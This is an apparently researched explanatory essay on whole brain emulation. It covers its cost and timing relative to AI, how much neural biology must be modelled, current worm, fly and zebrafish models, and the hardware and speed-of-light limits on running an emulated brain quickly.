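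A saving of this size would probably reduce fidelity. Twenty chips hold about 1.6 terabytes in their fast memory, and a human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, which leaves less than a tenth of a bit for each. A program that small could not record every synapse separately, so it would have to be a condensed version trained to behave like the full emulation, which makes it closer to a simulation. The memo's guess is that this might work for the next few seconds of somebody's behaviour, with much less confidence about how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years.

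Cheaper chips could produce the same saving without loss of fidelity. The memo's estimate uses 2026 rental prices for a machine that might not run until the 2040s. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would fall about a thousandfold in twenty years, which is roughly when Schons expects the first human emulation. Emulations might eventually become cheaper than people, but they would not catch up with AI, because AI runs on chips too and its costs would fall by the same proportion.

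### Whether the order could change

A halt to AI development would give emulation time to catch up. The memo treats this as the strongest argument for funding emulation research, but gives the scenario only a 1 per cent chance. It gets that figure by multiplying two guesses, a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10 per cent chance that governments could sustain a halt.

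A halt would also have to last long enough, and how long that is depends on when it begins. If it has the same risk h of collapsing each year, as the memo assumes for each month, its chance of lasting T years is

e^(−hT)

If such halts last five years on average, h is 0.2. Suppose governments stop development when AI can already do most of the neuroscience, and an emulation takes one more year. The halt then has an 82 per cent chance of lasting until the emulation is ready. If they stop while AI is much weaker and the emulation takes twenty years, the chance is about 2 per cent. Supporters of this plan therefore need AI development to stop after AI can help with emulation but before it makes emulation pointless.

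AI might also speed up neuroscience without any halt, and it already has to some extent. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse's connectome would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough. Part of the improvement comes from PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research that cuts the proofreading by a factor of about 80. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, credits AI with helping to produce better tools and models of the brain. Looking back at predictions from 2014, he concludes that neuroscientists are very bad at forecasting exponential technology, which is a reason not to take a date in the late 2040s too seriously.

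Schons himself doubts that such gains will multiply, because the work has dozens of stages and many depend on chemistry. If half of a twenty-year programme is waiting for tissue, making everything else instantaneous still leaves ten years. Proofreading a human brain at the rate researchers achieved on one well-known sample would occupy 150 million people for a year, and a tool 80 times better would reduce that to nearly two million.

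Faster neuroscience could shorten the gap between AI and emulation. It is less likely to make emulation come first, because an AI that could do most of the work on an emulation would already be close to replacing top researchers. The exception would be a specialised system that was extremely good at biology and not much else.

### Paying for a human mind

Price aside, some people want emulations because they expect an emulated person to have human values from the start, while a machine of another design might not. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon does not regard a world of emulations as stable, but suggests that it might help people build safe AI. The organiser of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about a crash programme, described the proposal as "huge if true".

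A government that thought its survival was at stake could afford a few emulations even at the memo's prices. Ten would cost about $3.5 billion a year to run. But living people also have human values, and the government could hire them for $200 an hour. An emulation would be worth the extra money only for its speed, the ability to copy it or some improvement to its mind. At five times human speed, it would probably be too slow to supervise AI systems that worked thousands of times faster than a person.

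The more ambitious plan is to make a trusted emulation gradually cleverer until it is a superintelligence with human values. AI developers would have to hold back in the meantime, even though their systems would be better than the emulation and easier to improve. According to the memo, the emulation also may not stay trustworthy, since quite small chemical changes can alter a person's character. Researchers can study human values by interviewing living people or examining language models trained on human writing, neither of which requires killing someone to scan their brain.

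These objections are strong against using emulations as a workforce. They are weaker when someone wants a particular person to make a few important decisions and does not believe that interviews or language models can capture how that person would think about a situation nobody has faced before. This use would require a faithful emulation, though, and Schons expects the first ones to be generic.

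### Partial emulations

Some people who worry about AI go further and argue that emulation research would make AI arrive even sooner. Some of the knowledge needed for a working emulation is much harder to obtain than the rest, so researchers would have parts of an emulation long before a whole one. AI developers could use those parts immediately. For example, if neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns so much from so few examples, a developer could use the method in an AI system without reproducing any particular person's memories.

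Filling the gaps with machine learning would make the problem worse. A team that didn't know the brain's rule for some process could train a substitute that worked equally well, which would make the program more capable without making it more like a person. Secrecy might keep the results from spreading, but few projects of this size could keep their secrets for decades. On this argument, emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely, even if a complete emulation would be very valuable. Mapping the brain's wiring may be an exception, since a map alone does not show how the brain learns.

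The memo estimates that the effect on AI would be tiny. It lists twenty major innovations in AI and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to process images. It then supposes that neuroscience contributes 3 per cent of current progress in AI, and that a $100 million emulation programme would amount to 7 per cent of a year's relevant neuroscience:

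0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The memo gives several figures for the neuroscience budget, from $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year. With these figures, the answer ranges from about a quarter of a day to just over two days, so the conclusion still holds.

However, the calculation assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more useful to AI than a dollar spent on any other relevant neuroscience. People who fear partial emulations believe it is more useful, because emulation researchers would be trying to recover exactly the mechanisms that make human brains intelligent. A single discovery of that kind could matter more than the average suggests. The memo allows a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight worth five years of progress, but still divides the credit in proportion to spending.

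If AI replaces top researchers in 2027, partial emulations will have almost no time to speed up AI development. They would matter more during a long halt on training larger models, when a laboratory might still be free to study how an emulated cortex learns.

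## How much of the brain must be copied

The date and price of an emulation depend on how much of the brain's machinery its builders have to copy, and nobody knows how much that is. Zanichelli and colleagues list candidates besides neurons and synapses, including hormones, ion concentrations, drifting signal molecules and glia, the brain's non-neural cells. They think only experiments can show which matter. How much must be copied also depends on what the emulation is meant to do.

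### Three standards

The least demanding standard is that an emulation behaves like a brain for a few seconds, with roughly the right activity and movements in response to what it senses. A working mind would have to think and learn as well as a human for years. A faithful copy would have to be a particular person, with her memories, loyalties and ways of deciding. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on separate scales, including one for learning, which runs from none through seconds and days to years, and one for how much of a personality the model reproduces.

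Most of the routes to superintelligence in this debate need a working mind. The thesis that Bostrom imagines an emulation writing in an afternoon takes more than four subjective years of study. An emulation that behaved correctly for only ten seconds would be useless for this, though one of his distorted emulations might be able to do it. Deutsch's view also requires a working mind, because understanding something new changes what a person knows. Hanson's economy could run with less learning, since his spurs work for only a day, but it needs more memory, since an emulated lawyer has to remember the law.

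Shulman's loyal experts would have to keep the original person's values, which comes closer to requiring a faithful copy, as does the plan to have one trusted person make decisions about AI. For Vinge, no copy would be accurate enough, because even a perfect copy of a human mind is still a human mind.

A more faithful copy of a person does not necessarily think better. An emulation mainly needs the right rules for how neurons respond and change in order to think and learn, and these rules are probably much the same in everybody, but it also needs accurate measurements of a particular person's brain to be that person. An emulation built from an excellent scan with poor learning rules might recognise her husband but be unable to form new memories of his visits. Even a generic emulation of the kind Schons expects would be a better candidate for superintelligence than this one if it had the right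 rules.

### From wiring to chemistry

The coarsest useful description of a brain is its connectome. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a table of numbers in which entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The table may also mark whether each connection excites or inhibits its target. It does not give the exact strength of a synapse, the time a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the neurons on either side. Modellers have to measure those separately, borrow them from other studies, or guess.

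To run the wiring as a program, they also need a rule for what each neuron does with its inputs. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a single point that adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for a whole fruit-fly brain. Between spikes, each neuron's voltage v follows

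dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

Here V_rest is the resting voltage and g is the input from other neurons, which jumps when one of them fires and then fades over about 5 milliseconds. T, about 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds. In the fly model a neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. Each synapse adds only 0.275 millivolts to g, and most of that fades before the voltage fully responds, so about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

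A neuron has branches, and the voltage can differ between them. Two signals that arrive close together on the neuron may therefore have a different effect from two that arrive far apart. A model that treats the neuron as a single point cannot reproduce this difference. A more detailed model divides each neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out. Its builders can get the neuron's shape from electron microscopy, but they also need to know the type and number of channels in each compartment, which electron microscopy doesn't show.

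The next level down is the molecular state of the cell, such as which receptors are at each synapse and which genes are active. These molecules affect how a synapse responds now and how it will change later. Expansion microscopy can label some of them, but most existing connectomes have few such labels.

Neurons also communicate outside synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein fragments that can drift to cells with no direct connection to the sender. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons but more than 300 neuropeptides, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Researchers have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs, and the peptides' effects last from seconds to hours. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not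 predict, because some travelled outside the synapses.

Glia may matter as well. Mu and colleagues (2019), cited in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025), found that glia accumulate evidence that an action is futile and then suppress that action, so a model made only of neurons might continue it.

An emulation does not necessarily have to include every molecule. By Sandberg and Bostrom's test, a detail matters only if leaving it out causes errors larger than the brain's own noise. A cruder model can also sometimes represent an effect without its cause. For example, a single number for hunger might replace several hormones, though someone would first have to know what those hormones do.

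### Why learning is harder to copy than signalling

Neuroscientists have had good equations for the electrical behaviour of a neuron since the 1950s. They can inject a current into a cell through an electrode, watch the response within milliseconds and repeat the experiment a thousand times in a morning, so they find out almost at once if a model neuron fires at the wrong moment.

Plasticity works on several timescales. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for less than a second, others change over minutes or hours, and the brain grows and removes connections over days or weeks. The slower changes depend on gene activity, protein production and sleep. To work out the rule for a slow change, researchers would like to know the full state of a synapse beforehand, every signal that reached it over the following days, and its state afterwards. The microscopes that show a synapse in the most detail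 require dead tissue, so they can capture only one of the two states.

Recordings from living animals are also too short. Zanichelli and colleagues find that, in every species they cover, the longest recording lasts at most a hundredth of the animal's life. A model could match all of a two-hour recording and still have the wrong rules for learning, because the brain changes so little in that time.

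A person can still think in the moment when learning fails. A patient on a sedative such as midazolam may talk sensibly to the surgeon and remember none of it the next day. The drug leaves the brain's wiring intact, and much of the signalling still works well enough for conversation. An emulation with a comparable chemical error might pass a short interview even though it could not form lasting memories.

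Research on plasticity is progressing, at least in small circuits. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a connectome with other data to explain how part of the hindbrain learns to predict sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The model covers one specialised circuit, and nobody has done the same for the cortex.

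### Worms

The worm ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and its whole nervous system would fit comfortably on a home computer. The most complete model, BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), includes 136 of the worm's neurons. Each simulated neuron has many compartments, and the model uses 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive 96 muscles in a simulated body, whose movements change what the neurons sense. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant, much as real worms do.

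The builders also compared correlations between the activity of pairs of neurons in the model with those in living worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the builders had chosen the synapses' properties to reproduce observed activity, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They had tested only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from single cells.

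BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and nearly all of its behaviour. Real worms learn to approach smells they associate with food and avoid those they associate with harm, but BAAIWorm has no such memories. No worm model yet includes neuropeptides, and the experiments by Randi and colleagues suggest that this is a serious omission.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks, which are simulations in the strict sense, predicted neural activity only up to about 20 seconds ahead. If errors kept shrinking at the same rate with more data, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

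### Flies

The fly model by Shiu and colleagues is the best evidence that wiring alone can reproduce much of a brain's activity. It has 127,400 neurons, all with identical electrical properties, and takes its connections from the connectome. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or mouthpart, in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in one of 100 runs.

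The model also predicted that activating one group of taste neurons would discourage feeding. This surprised biologists, because earlier work had suggested that those neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. Experiments on living flies confirmed the prediction.

Overall, the model was right about 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that the team could test, although this figure slightly overstates its accuracy. In the largest set of tests, the model predicted which of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis. It was right about 101 (95 per cent), but only 14 types had any effect, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model did find ten of the 14. Its accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84 per cent, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

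The model's mistakes show some of what it leaves out. It wrongly treated a cell type called Usnea as unimportant for feeding. When the researchers disrupted the production of neuropeptides in those cells, flies behaved as though the cells had been silenced, so Usnea probably relies on a kind of signal that the model lacks. The model also fails where a neuron works by inhibiting another that is already active, because none of its neurons fires without stimulation. It also has no hunger, hormones or learning.

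Eon Systems' simulated fly of March 2026 uses this model as its brain. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced the result and credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". That number matches the score for the earlier brain model, which had no body. That score mostly measured whether the right neurons responded or the proboscis moved, not how accurately a virtual fly behaved overall.

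Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more careful account. The fly's walking comes from controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies. The brain model steers these controllers through a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain, and the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Signals from the eyes reach the brain model but hardly influence behaviour, so the company calls them "decorative". The company also acknowledges that the demonstration does not prove structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

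In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a simulated animal can walk realistically without an accurate copy of its brain. They gave a simulated fly body the connectome of a worm, which has no legs. They connected signals from the body to the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained a separate network to convert the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked convincingly. Brunton and colleagues call the model "biologically meaningless" and argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because all the learning happened in the network that controlled the legs.

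This criticism applies most to Eon's walking, for which the brain model supplies little more than direction and speed. It applies less to the feeding and grooming, because Shiu and colleagues had already checked those circuits in living flies. Mineault makes a similar criticism of a wave of online demonstrations in September 2026 and concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". In one of them, a fly connectome plays the video game *Beat Saber*, but the demonstration's maker admitted that it could play only the track it had trained on.

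The connectome behind those demonstrations was new and much more complete, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Januszewski and Jain describe it as the largest yet by number of neurons. The nerve cord, which corresponds to our spinal cord, contains circuits that Eon had to replace with trained controllers. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes another map, which suggests that local circuits share control of behaviour with the brain. Both are maps, not running models, so neither reproduces any behaviour, but they should let modellers replace some of their guesses about how the brain controls the body.

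Even a perfect emulation of a fly's brain would be an uncertain guide to emulating a human's. Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what flies do, whereas a mammal's cortex gets much of its function from learning. A model with fixed connections may therefore work best for a fly.

### Zebrafish

Zebrafish larvae are transparent vertebrates, so researchers can observe activity in nearly the whole brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it watched moving patterns and flashes. It tested how well various programs could predict the next 30 seconds of activity from either the previous four seconds or four minutes.

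Most programs did better than simple guesses, but not always by much. One such guess was that each neuron would repeat its average past response to a pattern. With four seconds of data, fewer than half of the runs beat that guess at the end of the 30 seconds, though the programs did better with four minutes. Programs that combined the activity records of different neurons had no clear advantage over those that treated each neuron separately. Since neurons influence one another, these programs were predicting the brain's activity without capturing much of how it works.

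The errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably helps the fish learn and remember. That would fit the view that learning is the hardest part to model, although a more active region could also produce larger errors. The recording captured about one frame a second, too slow to show individual spikes. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error is unavoidable noise.

None of the programs used the fish's wiring. Lueckmann and colleagues preserved and imaged the same brain so that later models could use its wiring. Januszewski and Jain report that a preliminary dataset combining activity and structure from a single larva is now public. This dataset will allow a much better test of whether structure predicts activity, but still only over a couple of hours.

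### A mind that cannot remember its conclusions

A human brain model with fixed connections might still hold a thought for a while, because activity can circulate among neurons without changing them. It could perhaps follow a sentence and answer a simple question, but it would lose the thought once the activity changed.

This would cancel most of the benefit of speed. Suppose a fixed model can keep a thought going for one subjective minute. At 10,000×, it finishes that minute in six thousandths of a second and then has to start again. It gets 14.4 million subjective minutes in a day, but it still can't complete a chain of thought longer than one minute in its head. An ordinary emulation at the same speed could spend the day on a chain of reasoning 27 years long.

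Taking notes would help less than one might expect. People read about 250 words a minute, so a mind that forgot everything after a minute could never take in a summary much longer than 250 words. It could follow short written instructions one at a time, but then most of the intelligence would have to be in the instructions, as with Bostrom's poodles.

Large language models can do long tasks although their connections normally stay fixed while they work, because they can consult thousands of words of earlier text at every step. A brain takes in text a few words at a time and relies on changes in its synapses to keep what it has read. Engineers might add something like a language model's memory to an emulation, but they would first have to learn how the brain represents what it reads, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

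A fixed model might be good at quick judgements, such as spotting a tumour in an X-ray, and could make enormous numbers of them. To write a thesis, it would need plasticity that kept working for years. The plasticity would not have to be perfect, since people with rather poor memories have done excellent research.

### Errors at speed

Running an emulation faster makes its faults appear sooner. At 10,000× human speed, a fault that takes 30 subjective days (43,200 minutes) to appear shows up after 4.3 minutes. At a million times human speed, it appears in 2.6 seconds. Writing the thesis in Bostrom's four-hour example would take about 56 of these 30-day periods. The builders could restart the emulation from a saved file every four minutes, but each restart would also lose a month of its work.

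Small errors can also build up. Suppose a mistake in the learning rules strengthens some synapses by 0.1 per cent per subjective day. During a two-hour recording they would change by less than a hundredth of one per cent, which no experimenter would notice. After ten subjective years they would be

1.001^3,650 ≈ 38

times too strong. At 10,000×, those ten years take less than nine hours.

Living brains have ways of preventing this. Neurons that become too active tend to weaken their inputs, and those that become too quiet tend to strengthen them. An emulation that included these processes might correct many of its own small errors. However, these processes are slow forms of plasticity, so modellers understand them less well than the signals they regulate.

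Speed also helps the builders find faults. They could run an emulation for 30 subjective years in little more than a day and see whether it had seizures or stopped responding. It would be harder to tell whether its judgement had slowly got worse, because they would need to compare it with living brains, which would take 30 years to age as much.

### A test in a small animal

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying small animals in as much detail as possible and finding out by experiment which parts matter. Flies would suit this test because complete wiring maps exist and a fly can learn to avoid an odour that comes with an electric shock.

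Researchers could train ten flies, choosing at random which of two odours to pair with a shock for each fly. A second team, without knowing the choices, would scan the brains and build an emulation of each. The team would have to fix the connections between brain and body in advance, so that it could not tune the behaviour afterwards. The chance that all ten emulations would avoid the odour paired with their fly's shock by luck is about one in a thousand. A version with the same body but shuffled wiring should fail, which would guard against another digital sphinx.

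That would show that a scan can preserve an individual memory. To test for a working fly mind, the researchers would then teach the emulations and living flies the same new thing, and run the emulations for 30 subjective days. The emulations should learn and forget at about the same rate as the living flies, and still groom and feed normally at the end.

If the fly emulations passed, the researchers could repeat the test without neuropeptides, then without glia, then with simpler neurons. The simplest version that still passed would show how much of the brain a fly emulation needs. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause might be a missing biological detail or a bad scan. Even if a fly emulation succeeded, the same details might not be enough for a mammal, whose cortex depends much more on learning, so it would be sensible to repeat the test in mice before scanning a person.

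## How fast computers could run an emulated brain

An emulation running at 10,000× human speed could write a thesis in an afternoon, but nobody knows whether a computer could run a brain that fast. Hanson's economy of emulations assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, which he thinks would probably hold up to about a million times human speed. The LessWrong memo of April 2026 puts the limit at about 5× on present clusters of AI chips. These estimates differ by a factor of 200,000, mainly because they are for different machines.

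### Two estimates of the top speed

*Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, compares the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, roughly one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs. The fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, so they could complete 10,000 cycles in 15 billionths of a second. If 10,000 cycles are enough to compute whether a neuron fires, and the hardware simulates all the neurons in parallel, the emulation runs about 1.3 million times as fast as a brain. The chapter's estimate also assumes that energy and cooling are cheap enough to make such fast circuits worth using.

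The memo starts from a machine that somebody could rent today, with 20,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and has to process all of them before simulated time can advance by a tenth of a millisecond. The memo keeps the number of chips fixed because the emulation needs all 20,000 to fit in memory, and adding more would make each emulation more expensive.

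This accounts for part of the disagreement, since the memo's limit applies to speed without extra hardware, while Hanson expects buyers to pay for more hardware. He also has in mind special-purpose machines that nobody has built. The two calculations also divide time differently, because the memo's emulation updates each neuron 200 times in 20 milliseconds, which would leave 50 of Hanson's 10,000 cycles for each update.

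### How much arithmetic a brain needs

Estimates of the arithmetic vary enormously, mostly because they assume different levels of biological detail.

| Estimate | What the program reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2020) | The brain's job, by any efficient method | 10^15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), least detailed | The combined activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | When each neuron fires | 10^18 |
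| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | The electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, protein complexes | Where groups of proteins are within each cell | 10^30 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues (2025), more realistic scenario | Neurons with five compartments, and synapses with short-term changes | 1.4 × 10^19 |

Zanichelli and colleagues work out two scenarios, and the memo uses the more realistic one. It has 86 billion neurons, each needing about 345 operations per step, and 170 trillion synapses, each needing eight. With 10,000 steps in a second, the total is

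(86 × 10^9 × 345 + 170 × 10^12 × 8) × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98 per cent of this. An H100 chip can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second when it runs an AI model, but most of that speed comes from circuits built for multiplying large tables of numbers, which are of little use for a brain model. The rest of the chip can do 67 trillion operations a second, so running the brain model in real time would take about 209,000 chips.

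Most of the work on synapses is unnecessary, however. A neuron in the cortex fires between one and five times a second, so no spike arrives during nearly all of a synapse's 10,000 updates each second. Between spikes, the synapse's state fades along a known curve. An event-driven program therefore updates the synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how far its state has faded. That takes about 100 operations per spike instead of 80,000 per second.

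Computation for synapses falls about 800-fold if neurons fire once a second, but the total falls only 44-fold because the neurons still need updating at every step. The memo's author expects a 10-fold to 50-fold reduction in practice, doubles the arithmetic to allow for long-term plasticity, which the 2025 scenario leaves out, and halves the computation needed for each operation by using less precise numbers. The result is about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which would keep roughly 5,000 chips busy, while the other 15,000 are needed for their memory.

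### Why memory and links now matter more

A single graphics processor can now simulate an entire nervous system the size of an insect's, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They conclude that the main hardware limits for mammals are now memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic.

The program must store the strength of every synapse, the neuron it leads to and some of its recent history. With plasticity, this comes to about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes), which would fill the memory of 44,000 H100s. The memo's lower figure of 20,000 comes from rounding and from assuming that the builders can delete roughly the weakest half of the synapses, but nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model. By the memo's forecast, the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s each, that is enough for about 2,000 emulations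 if the chips did nothing else.

A chip must also read its memory fast enough. If the program updated every synapse at every step, it would have to read 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, or 27 million terabytes a second. One H100 reads about three terabytes a second, so this would take nine million of them, 43 times as many as the arithmetic requires.

The event-driven method reduces the traffic to about 11,000 terabytes a second for an emulation running in real time. In theory, 20,000 chips could move 60,000 terabytes a second, but the synapses that a spike affects are scattered around the memory. The memo therefore estimates that the chips would reach only 10 to 30 per cent of their rated speed, or 6,000 to 18,000 terabytes a second.

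These figures suggest that the memo's own limit of 5× may be too high. At that speed the emulation would need about 54,000 terabytes a second, which is three to nine times what the chips could supply. Deleting half the synapses and storing the others in a third less space would cut this to about 18,000 terabytes a second. The chips would then reach 5× only at the favourable end of the range, and about 1.7× at the other end.

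The links between chips are hard to use efficiently because spikes make very small messages. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their messages averaged 357 bytes, while network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sending the messages one at a time would have used about 4 per cent of a link's capacity. The program therefore bundles messages going the same way, and it ran 59 to 262 per cent faster than a version using standard methods. It still averaged about 1 per cent of the machine's peak arithmetic rate, largely because delivering a spike involves many scattered reads from memory and very little calculation.

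Slowing an emulation down also saves little once memory is the main cost. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. Hanson expects cost to stay proportional to speed down to about a millionth of human speed. On the memo's figures, however, memory is the main cost even at human speed, so running at a hundredth of that speed would cost almost as much, unless the owners moved the emulation to slower and cheaper memory.

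### The time available for each step

The emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so the machine has 100 microseconds to compute each step at human speed, and proportionally less at higher speeds. In each step, each of the memo's chips must do 345 operations for each of its 4.3 million neurons, or about 1.5 billion operations. At the lower precision, a chip does 130 trillion operations a second, so this takes about 11 microseconds. At 5× human speed, the chip has 20 microseconds per step, which leaves about nine for delivering spikes and communicating with other chips. At 10× it has ten microseconds, which is too short to finish the arithmetic. At 100× it has one microsecond, which is roughly how long a message takes to cross the network.

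The result for 10× depends on keeping the number of chips at 20,000. With n chips, each has fewer neurons to update. If all the chips must exchange messages between steps, and this takes L microseconds, the top speed is

s = 100 / (11 × 20,000/n + L)

On LineShine a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop. Using that for L gives these speeds:

| Chips | Arithmetic per step | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
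| 20,000 | 11 microseconds | 8× |
| 200,000 | 1.1 microseconds | 46× |
| 2,000,000 | 0.11 microseconds | 85× |

The formula leaves out the work of delivering spikes, so real machines would be slower. But it shows that a buyer could probably reach 10× by adding chips, much as Hanson would expect. By the same formula, speed stops rising in proportion to the number of chips well before 100×. A hundred times as many chips would make the emulation only about ten times faster, and no number of chips would get it past 93×.

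That ceiling exists only because every chip has to wait for every other chip at every step, which a brain model doesn't require. A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre and doesn't affect the receiving neuron until it arrives. In the model by Feng and colleagues, a message has an average of 75.7 steps before it is due, and some have as many as 354. The program first sends the spikes that are due immediately, then uses any spare capacity to send others early. Most communication therefore takes place while the processors are doing other work.

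If a spike takes time D to reach its target in the brain, and the computer's message takes time L, the message will arrive in time as long as

s ≤ D / L

With a network delay of 1.07 microseconds, an emulation can run at most 93 times real time if a spike must arrive within one simulated step of 0.1 milliseconds. If the spike has 75.7 steps to arrive, the limit would rise to about 7,100×. Even between neighbouring neurons, a signal takes about half a millisecond to cross a chemical synapse, which would allow roughly 470×.

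The builders would therefore keep neurons that are close together in the brain on the same or adjacent chips, and use the slower network for long connections. They would have less freedom in placing neurons joined by electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells with almost no delay. The memo's 100× limit comes from one way of organising the program, and speeds of several hundred times look possible with a better one. Reaching them would take many more chips, or chips designed for the purpose.

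### Why clock rates are misleading

Ege Erdil explains in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that we can't infer how fast a computer thinks from how much faster transistors switch than neurons fire. One tick of a chip's clock, about a billionth of a second, is too short to complete any useful piece of thinking. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Multiplying two tables of numbers takes the chip at least 4.5 microseconds, and doing so efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

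A large language model might have to do 200 of these multiplications in a row to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. At 100 microseconds each, that takes 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks about 28 million times for each token. The chip can work on many requests at once, but this doesn't speed up a single chain of thought, because each token depends on the ones before it. Newer systems are faster, but they still produce far fewer than a billion tokens a second.

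The same objection applies to the calculation in *Scales*, which uses the switching time of the fastest known circuits. A processor's clock ticks much more slowly than those circuits switch, because a signal must pass through many transistors in turn between ticks. An H100 runs at about 1.755 billion ticks a second, so 10,000 ticks take 5.7 microseconds. Dividing 20 milliseconds by this gives a speed of 3,500×, compared with 1.3 million× in the original calculation.

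A speedup of a million times looks even harder to reach with the memo's time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Each step would have to finish in 0.1 nanoseconds, but one clock cycle of an H100 lasts nearly six times as long. Even a chip that completed a whole step in one cycle would reach only 175,000×. A more realistic design might give each neuron a circuit that did its 345 operations one after another. Each step would then take 0.2 microseconds, which would allow about 500×, or more if the circuit handled the neuron's compartments in parallel.

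Special-purpose chips would help because they could give each circuit its own memory beside it, which would remove most of the delay in fetching data, and leave out parts that a brain model never uses. In the discussion below Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips argues that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection could run a brain-like network about a million times faster than a brain. The engineer estimates that this hardware would take 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 for a network with 175 billion connections. A brain has about a thousand times as many connections, so by the same estimate it would need as much silicon as about 300 million H100s. Sharing each circuit among many synapses would save most of this silicon, since few synapses are active at any moment, but would make the machine slower.

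The distance signals must travel also limits speed. According to a reply in the same discussion, a machine with 10^15 of these circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and light can cross one kilometre only 300,000 times a second. If the whole machine had to share one clock, it could run no more than about 300 times as fast as a brain that works in millisecond steps. The engineer answers that the chips don't all need the same clock, which is right for the same reason that distant neurons don't need to exchange messages at every step. But signals still have to arrive on time, and they can't travel faster than light.

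### The limit set by the speed of light

To keep up, a signal must cross the computer at least as quickly, in the emulation's subjective time, as a nerve signal crosses the brain. If v is the speed of the nerve signal and c is the speed of light, the greatest possible speed factor is

s = (c / v) × (length of brain / length of machine)

The fastest nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. A machine the size of a brain could therefore run at up to 2.5 million times human speed. For a machine 100 metres across, compared with a brain 15 centimetres across, the limit would fall to about 3,700 times. Signals in real circuits travel at roughly half the speed of light, which halves both figures.

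This ceiling is too strict in another respect. Fibres that carry signals at 120 metres per second mostly run between the muscles and the spinal cord. A connection inside the brain that carries signals at 10 metres per second would allow a speedup 12 times as large, or about 45,000× in the larger machine. The builders could also place strongly connected regions next to each other, so that few signals had to cross the whole building.

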